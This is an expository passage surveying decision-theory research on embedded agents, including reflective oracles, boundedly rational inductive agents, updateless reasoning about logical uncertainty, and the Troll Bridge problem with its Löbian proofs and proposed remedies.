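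Ties matter because a rational player in Matching Pennies has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. One of the impossibility theorems relies on how unlikely such a tie is when payoffs vary slightly at random. The oracle can create a tie because some of the programs in the players' beliefs never halt, and it fills in their missing outputs so that the two expected payoffs are equal.

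If the players do not know the game either, a Bayesian player may never learn it, because exploring looks too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. A player picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. For any given margin, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best reply tends to 1 over time.

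Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the strategies based on them. This means a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, but in general it can't determine how close the latest one is. The assumption that all the players share one oracle is harder to defend. Wyeth and colleagues see little justification for it among separate agents, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

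The assumption is more natural when the agent is predicting itself. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of Marcus Hutter's idealised learner AIXI, predicts its future actions instead of planning them. It has beliefs about its own strategy as well as its environment, and picks the action that looks best if its later actions follow those beliefs. The original analysis assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered, but gave no set of strategies for which this held. Wyeth and colleagues show that this holds for the oracle-based set, but a further technical condition of the original convergence result remains unproven.

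*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a single model to predict both its own actions and its observations. The agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that assigns probability c to its opponent making the same move as itself expects 2c from cooperating and c + 3(1 − c) from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above three quarters. Against an exact copy, c is 1, so the agent cooperates.

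In this model, a belief in similarity might come from the agents' prior, which gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the true world is among those the agents consider, and prove that the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. Those beliefs come to match what the agent sees, but it never sees the results of actions it does not take. An agent that always defects may therefore be wrong about what would happen if it cooperated, just as the agent that always took the 5 was wrong about the 10.

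### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems. In each, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The problem defines a reward only for the option the agent takes, so the theory does not address what reward another option would have given.

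The agent also has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It rejects hypotheses only for cause. Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have followed its recommendations in some set of test rounds, and the hypothesis's record on those tests, the sum of (reward − promise), must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

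In the 5-and-10 problem, scaled to rewards of 0.5 and 1, the hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" is correct in every test. Its record therefore stays at 0, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must receive 1 on average, so it takes the 10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

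The same argument applies to a problem in which a logically omniscient agent would contradict itself. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly predicted its own choice would always see that the option it wasn't going to choose was better. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5, because doing so reliably yields the promised reward, while the other option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it.

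A BRIA can be built as an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypothesis number i also gets an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so it can always eventually afford another test, but the allowances for all hypotheses together total less than 2/n in round n, which shrinks toward zero. The rich trader who kept the inductor's agent away from the 10 would be unable to do so here, because a hypothesis can't win the auction by predicting that another's recommendation will turn out badly. It can affect the choice only by promising more than its rivals and then having the agent test that promise.

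This construction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses on its list. However, Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no BRIA can run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it considers, so the agent is never one of its own hypotheses.

BRIAs learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb problem if the predictor foresees every choice, including the tests. If the predictor fails to foresee the tests, the agent finds the closed box empty whenever it tries taking only that box, and it is no longer guaranteed to learn to take one box. Tests can go wrong in the same ways as other forms of exploration. They can also do irreversible harm, and the criterion guarantees good behaviour only in the long run.

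Two BRIAs that play the same game repeatedly can reach a wide range of outcomes. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any distribution of joint moves that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs on average, some pair of BRIAs converges to a distribution arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, if the BRIAs' hypotheses include the simplest fixed strategies, each player gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the maximin payoff is 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate.

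This result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, in which patient players sustain cooperation by threatening future punishment. But BRIAs consider only the current round and make no threats. Cooperation can last because the hypothesis "defect and get 3" fails its tests if the opponent happens to defect in the rounds when it is tested. By contrast, learning methods that minimise regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and what other actions would have earned, always end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In problems like the one with the 0.5 option, an agent can keep its regret low only by randomising. Oesterheld and colleagues choose not to require low regret, because minimising it can mean lower actual rewards.

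### A digit of pi as the coin

All these agents use whatever they learn, but in some problems an agent does better if it acts as though it had not learned something. One such problem is counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem in Dai's 2009 proposal. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, the agent can pay $10 on heads, and a perfect predictor gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · (−10) + ½ · 100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that uses updateless decision theory still pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

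Now let the "coin" be the millionth digit of pi, with an even digit counting as heads. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers someone who has to write the agent's decision algorithm before anyone can compute the digit. This person thinks even and odd are equally likely, so they again value paying at $45 and want the agent to pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* infers that an agent that can compute the digit and therefore refuses to pay is in a sense inconsistent, because its less clever creator would not have built it to refuse. It proposes that the agent should act on a "logical prior" inherited from creators who could not do the calculation. But if someone offers the agent an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and use the answer.

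A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but no correct verification could give that result. The predictor could suppose that the agent's calculation malfunctioned, but then the agent has reason to doubt its own calculations whenever it faces this problem. The difficulty doesn't arise with an ordinary coin, because both results are possible.

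It is also unclear how much mathematics the agent should ignore. Few people would pay if the coin flip were replaced by the third digit of pi, which they already know. One suggestion is to let the agent's earlier self think about each question for a time proportional to the question's length. "The trillionth digit of pi" takes few words to state but a long time to compute, so the agent would treat the digit as a fair coin and pay. It would refuse if the question were whether 206,892,346 is even, because it could answer that almost as soon as it had read the number.

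An agent that acts only on a logical inductor's latest prices does not learn to accept less on some days in order to earn more on average. Suppose the agent learns a random bit each day. A predictor does not know the bit but is otherwise far more powerful than the agent. The agent takes either 5 or 10. On days when the bit is 1, it also gets 100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 earns ½ · 5 + ½ · 110 = 57.5 on average. But when the bit is 0, taking the 5 brings no benefit that day, and when the bit is 1, the agent's choice does not affect what it would have done with a 0. It therefore takes the 10 every day and averages 10. Exploring does not help, because no single day's payoff shows the benefit of the better policy. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to bind itself to that policy,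 so it does not trust its later self. Poker players face the same problem, since a player who bets only on good hands reveals when they have one.

### What the prior would have to be like

Updateless decision theory solves the problem of the secret bit by going back to the agent's prior. Demski and colleagues warn that this is risky when the uncertainty is mathematical. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that deferred to them would make nearly arbitrary choices.

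They use another version of the mugging to show how an updateless agent can still learn. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. Suppose these convince it that the chance of heads is 99%. If the predictor bases its payout on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, paying is worth 0.99 · (−10) + 0.01 · 100 = −$8.90. The agent should therefore refuse, and should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But the predictor might instead base its payout on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after these tosses then adds 0.99 · (−10) + 0.5 · 100 = $40.10, multiplied by the probability of seeing them, to the agent's expected payoff, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw.

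In both cases, the agent chooses its policy using its prior. It acts as if it has learned from the practice tosses exactly when the predictor also takes them into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, ignoring them only when there is good reason to. A bad prior would then do less damage. They do not yet know which conditions on the agent's early beliefs would achieve this.

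It is also hard to say what the agent observes when it thinks. With a coin, we can list the possible observations, and a policy assigns an action to each. But thinking for longer both adds facts and shifts the agent's other beliefs, so Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. On any given day, however, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that stated all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore has no probability for the observations that the agent's policy is supposed to cover.

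Sam Eisenstat's proposed modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, imposes extra rules on beliefs about these very long sentences. The inductor's daily price changes then count as ordinary Bayesian updates on observations, which solves the problem of size. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about the consequences of taking a given action in a given state of belief. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further rules would help. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The other, suggested by Martín Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a general law at least as firmly as the law itself, even when the instance is a very long sentence. They have not proved that these rules are enough, and an earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced a version of updateless decision theory that Demski and colleagues do not consider very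 good.

### Which equilibrium do the agents reach?

Many games have several equilibria, and an agent that predicts its opponent perfectly in each may still end up in a bad one. Suppose two separate players face the red and green buttons that the forgetful agent pressed twice. Each gets 10 if both press green, 5 if both press red and nothing otherwise, so green is again the better choice if the other player presses it with probability above one third. There are three Nash equilibria: both press green, both press red, or each presses green with probability one third, in which case each player averages 3.33.

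If the players use a reflective oracle, the oracle determines which equilibrium they reach. Each player in effect queries whether the other presses green with probability above one third. The oracle is consistent if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers yes a third of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it, but the players have no influence over which oracle they get.

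The choices of Bayesian players who learn from experience depend on their initial beliefs as well as on the oracle. If both care mainly about the current round, and each starts more than two-thirds sure that the other will press red, both press red, and seeing this confirms their beliefs. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues can avoid this if they consider themselves similar enough to each other. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to match its choice whichever button it presses will always press green, because matching on green gives twice the reward of matching on red.

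The BRIA criterion rules out almost nothing in this game because a player can't guarantee itself more than 0. Any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0 on average is possible in the long run. For example, two BRIAs could press different buttons about 90% of the time and both press red in the remaining rounds, averaging about 0.5 each. The pattern they settle into depends on how they are built, including when each one runs its tests.

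An updateless agent chooses its policy before learning about the other player, so its choice depends on its prior. This works well when a single agent coordinates with itself, because all its decisions use the same prior. Two separately built agents may have different priors, so one may commit to green while the other commits to red.

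## What should an agent do when the outcome depends on whether its own logic is sound?

Most agents that reason by proof can rely on their logic without having to reason about whether it is reliable. In a problem called Troll Bridge, the payoff depends on exactly that. The results about it are Sam Eisenstat's, and Abram Demski wrote them up in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. For an agent that reasons in PA, the payoffs are as follows:

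- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent stays where it is

PA is consistent, so a program that crossed without thinking would get 10.

### Why a proof-based agent stays

The agent is a form of modal UDT. It makes these checks in order and acts on the first that succeeds:

- If PA proves that crossing leads to 10, cross.
- If PA proves that staying leads to 10, stay.
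- If PA proves that crossing leads to 0, cross.
- If PA proves that staying leads to 0, stay.
- Otherwise, stay.

Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose that PA proves D and that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that crossing leads to 10, or that it leads to 0. By the agent's code, it crosses only on one of these grounds.
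3. PA proves that the agent does not cross, because PA also proves D and the payoff cannot have two values.
4. PA proves that PA proves that crossing leads to 10. This follows from line 3 by internal necessitation, since a false antecedent implies anything.
5. PA proves that the agent crosses, from line 4 and the agent's first check.
6. PA is inconsistent, from lines 3 and 5.
7. The payoff is −10, from the troll's rule and the supposition that the agent crosses.
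8. So if PA proves D, then D is true. This line no longer depends on either supposition.
9. D, by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that crossing leads to −10. If it also proved that crossing leads to 10 or 0, it would be inconsistent, by lines 3 to 6. Since PA is consistent, both checks in favour of crossing fail, and the agent stays.

Demski's informal version of the proof applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general, because "A implies B" does not follow from "A implies (□B → B)". If it did, we could take B to be ⊥ and A to be the consistency of PA, and PA would prove its own inconsistency. Dropping both suppositions before using the theorem, as in line 8, avoids the problem.

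The numbered worlds used to work out matches between modal agents give the same result. At world 0, where every boxed statement is true, the agent crosses at its first check and gets −10. At every later world it stays. D is therefore true at every world, and so is a theorem of PA.

### What is wrong with the agent's reasoning?

Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. The agent has no evidence against PA, so it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. It also reasons as if crossing would make PA inconsistent, though no action can change what follows from PA's axioms.

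An outside observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should make the same inference, conclude that PA is inconsistent, and expect an explosion. A commenter argued that the agent should not use this inference while deciding, and Demski agreed. Eisenstat had made a similar diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which gives the problem without the troll. Line 2 goes from an effect, the agent's action, back to its cause, the success of the agent's proof search. To work out what an action causes, we normally cut the links between the action and its causes and follow only its effects. Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logic.

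### An agent that can weigh the risk

The second version in *Troll Bridge* shows that an agent that assigns probabilities also stays, even though it should be able to cross as a calculated risk. With payoffs of 10 and −10, crossing beats staying whenever the chance of an explosion is below one half.

This agent gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0. It follows a chicken rule for probabilities: if crossing has probability 0, it crosses, and if staying has probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking that action, and stays if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the chicken rule made the agent cross.

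1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves D and that the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, either crossing had probability 0 or it had a higher expected payoff than staying.
3. If crossing had a positive probability, its expected payoff was −10, because the agent gives the theorem D probability 1.
4. Staying pays 0, which is more, so crossing must have had probability 0.
5. By the troll's rule, the bridge blows up and the payoff is −10.
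6. So if the agent's logic proves D, then D is true, and by Löb's theorem the logic proves D.

Line 4 needs only that an explosion is worse than staying. The proof still works if the explosion is worse by 0.000001 instead of 10, although crossing would then be worth the risk unless the agent were more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. The agent's doubt about its own logic can be tiny too. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to its logic having failed. It expects to cross only in that case, so it assigns the same probability to crossing. Conditional on crossing, it is certain that its logic has failed and that the bridge will blow up. Staying is a mistake here, because an agent that crossed for the sake of the expected payoff would get 10.

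### Learning that the bridge is safe

An agent that sometimes crossed at random might learn that the bridge holds. But an agent that crosses at random isn't crossing on the merits either, so Demski has the troll blow up the bridge when the agent is exploring in this way, as well as when PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent proves that crossing on a given round leads to −10, and then crosses anyway. It can also prove that staying yields 0, so it did not cross to get a better outcome. Either it was exploring or PA is inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, so by Löb's theorem the agent can again prove that crossing leads to −10.

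Demski also reports a result about an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the bridge repeatedly. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. The post omits the proof of this result.

Demski's earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), sketches a proof that a related agent, which uses an inductor's early prices to choose a policy for using its later ones, eventually stops crossing. Once the inductor's beliefs are nearly consistent, a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing look bad, so the agent would cross only when exploring, and the Löbian argument follows. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this result. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. A commenter doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money favored crossing.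 Demski answered that this trader would lose its influence at once in a market that priced theorems at $1 as soon as a proof appeared. He thought a market that only moved quickly toward $1 might block the proof, though he would be surprised if it did. The result for logical inductors is therefore less secure than the others.

### The smoking lesion and the chicken rule

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. Philosophers often test it on the smoking lesion, an imagined case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent gives up smoking, even though it would enjoy it, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Most people find this silly, since giving up smoking has no effect on the lesion.

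Demski has come to think of the Troll Bridge problem as "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that proof-based agents are evidential too, because they add "I cross" to what they know and see what follows, just as they would with an observation.

This problem is worse than the smoking lesion in one respect. Smoking is a sign of the lesion whatever the agent believes, but crossing is a sign of bad logic only because the agent, when its logic is good, accepts a proof that crossing is bad and so doesn't cross.

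All these versions depend on a chicken rule or an equivalent, since the rule would make an agent with bad logic cross. Without one, an agent is open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. He sees two ways out of this dilemma. Either agents need some other protection against spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of counterpossibles, or Troll Bridge is too hard and we must accept that agents will fail it.

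### Is the reasoning sane after all?

One reader of the 2019 post found nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. The reader argued that if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player concludes that the move is bad, because only poor players endanger their queen and a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence.

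The reader answered that a player unsure of the checkmate would be right to distrust queen sacrifices. The reader also asked for a chess-like game in which such reasoning made an agent that requires proof do worse. Demski conceded that an odd-looking move can be good evidence of mistakes to come, but he still objected to circular cases. In these, the move looks bad only because the player expects later mistakes, and the player expects them only because the move looks bad.

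A proof-based agent has some defence against the charge of circularity because it cannot prove the bridge safe, which is a separate reason not to cross. The probabilistic agent does not need such a proof to cross, so its only reason not to is the Löbian argument itself. The case against the agents' reasoning therefore rests mainly on the probabilistic version.

### Does the result depend on details of the agent?

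The default action makes no difference to the proof-based agent above, though another reader suspected that the proof works only because the agent stays by default. PA has a short proof that staying yields 0, so the agent always acts by its fourth check and never reaches its default. Demski's more general answer is that the troll can adapt to the agent and blow up the bridge if the agent crosses by default.

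The order of the checks does matter. Suppose that, for each payoff, the agent checks staying before crossing. If PA were inconsistent, the first check would succeed and the agent would stay. So if it crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge holds. PA can prove this, and the agent crosses and gets 10. But a troll that blows up the bridge if PA+1 is inconsistent defeats this agent as well:

| Agent and troll | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 on |
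|---|---|---|---|
| Checks crossing first; troll tests PA | crosses, −10 | stays, 0 | stays, 0 |
| Checks staying first; troll tests PA | stays, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, 10 |
| Checks staying first; troll tests PA+1 | stays, 0 | crosses, −10 | stays, 0 |

The last column gives the agents' real behaviour. In the bottom row the agent crosses only at world 1, where PA+1 seems inconsistent, so PA again proves that crossing leads to −10.

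Another objection is that an agent with limited time might escape the argument because it may never find the proof that crossing is bad. If we read □ as "the agent finds a proof", the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replies that Critch's bounded version can replace it, but only under extra assumptions, because a limited search may miss the necessary proof.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes Eisenstat's agent, which takes action 1 if it finds a proof of at most n symbols that action 1 yields 10. Otherwise it takes action 2, which yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA can prove in only about log n symbols that action 1 yields 0. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and showing that it takes action 2. That proof must be longer than n symbols,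 because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

Eisenstat built the example to refute a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant had conjectured that if PA proves two conflicting claims about an untaken action, the claim with the much shorter proof describes what would really have happened. In this example, the claim with the shorter proof is that the payoff would have been 0, but by common sense it would have been 10.

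### Is the problem unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that nobody should expect an agent to do well on Troll Bridge. Most methods of learning by trial have an identifiable step at which they try an action to gain information, and someone could design a troll to punish exactly that step. Agents learn what their actions cause from such trials, so the troll removes what learning requires. The post makes an exception for Thompson sampling. After a commenter pointed out that this method picks its hypotheses at random, the author described a troll that would punish it, by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing is not the agent's highest-ranked action.

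Demski largely accepts this for agents that learn only from rewards, but he does not count their failures as Troll Bridge. If such an agent starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses every time and its expectation proves correct. A harsher troll could punish every crossing by an agent without a record of safe crossings, but then no agent could build a record, and refusing to cross would be sensible. In Troll Bridge itself, the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, even though it would be safe if it crossed.

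The first version is also less open to the charge of unfairness, because the payoff depends only on the agent's action and a fact of arithmetic, not on the agent's motives. An agent that searched for proofs in PA+1 would cross the bridge in this version, but it would fail to cross one that was safe only if PA+1 was consistent.

### Ways across the bridge

An agent can avoid the argument by being less than certain of what it has proved, since line 3 of the probabilistic proof then fails. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski calls this worryingly unprincipled. Following logic more closely protects an agent from losing bets, and the only reason to follow it less closely is that it happens to help here. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* may offer a better reason. It reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "provable" with "has a probability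 of at least 0.95", but it does not show how to build an agent that crosses.

A reader of the 2019 post suggested letting the agent stop thinking, or return to its earlier beliefs, when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski objected that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its beliefs had become reliable. Returning to earlier beliefs can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose someone rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers the scheme. An agent that discovers it and then returns to its earlier beliefs no longer knows which action earns the reward, and still gets the punishment.

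Demski's own proposal, from 2021, is that an agent should judge each action by a counterfactual expectation of what it would yield, as well as by the conditional expectation it gets from adding the action to what it knows. At minimum, the counterfactual expectation for the action it takes must match what then happens. Suppose such an agent expects 10 from crossing. A proof of D would lower its conditional expectation for crossing to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, so it could still cross for a good reason. "If PA proves D, then D" therefore no longer follows, and Löb's theorem does not produce a proof of D. Without that proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10.

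With so few constraints, the agent can make other mistakes. Demski argues that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones. The agent may also fail to learn from experience. Suppose it faces a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. It starts out believing that taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking only the closed box. Whenever it takes only the closed box and gets $10, it concludes that taking both would have given it $11, and nothing it observes can correct this belief.

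Demski therefore wants extra rules that make the two kinds of expectation agree wherever the agent gets good feedback, but let them differ in purely hypothetical cases. One option is bets on the result of crossing that return the stake if the agent stays. The prices of these bets would not change in response to a proof that crossing leads to −10. This would mean giving up the standard definition of conditional probability as a ratio. He had not yet built such an agent.

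A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two kinds of expectation differed. Demski answers that such a troll would punish everyone who did not reason evidentially. Since evidential agents already don't cross, nobody could get across, and not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

In the discussion of the 2021 post, Demski also considers infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning with hypotheses that may describe only part of the world. He finds it plausible that such a learner would cross, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it from crossing. But the learner does not have to treat proofs as certain, so it is unclear how to construct an interesting version of the problem for it, and its success might not show how an agent that does reason logically should think about the bridge.
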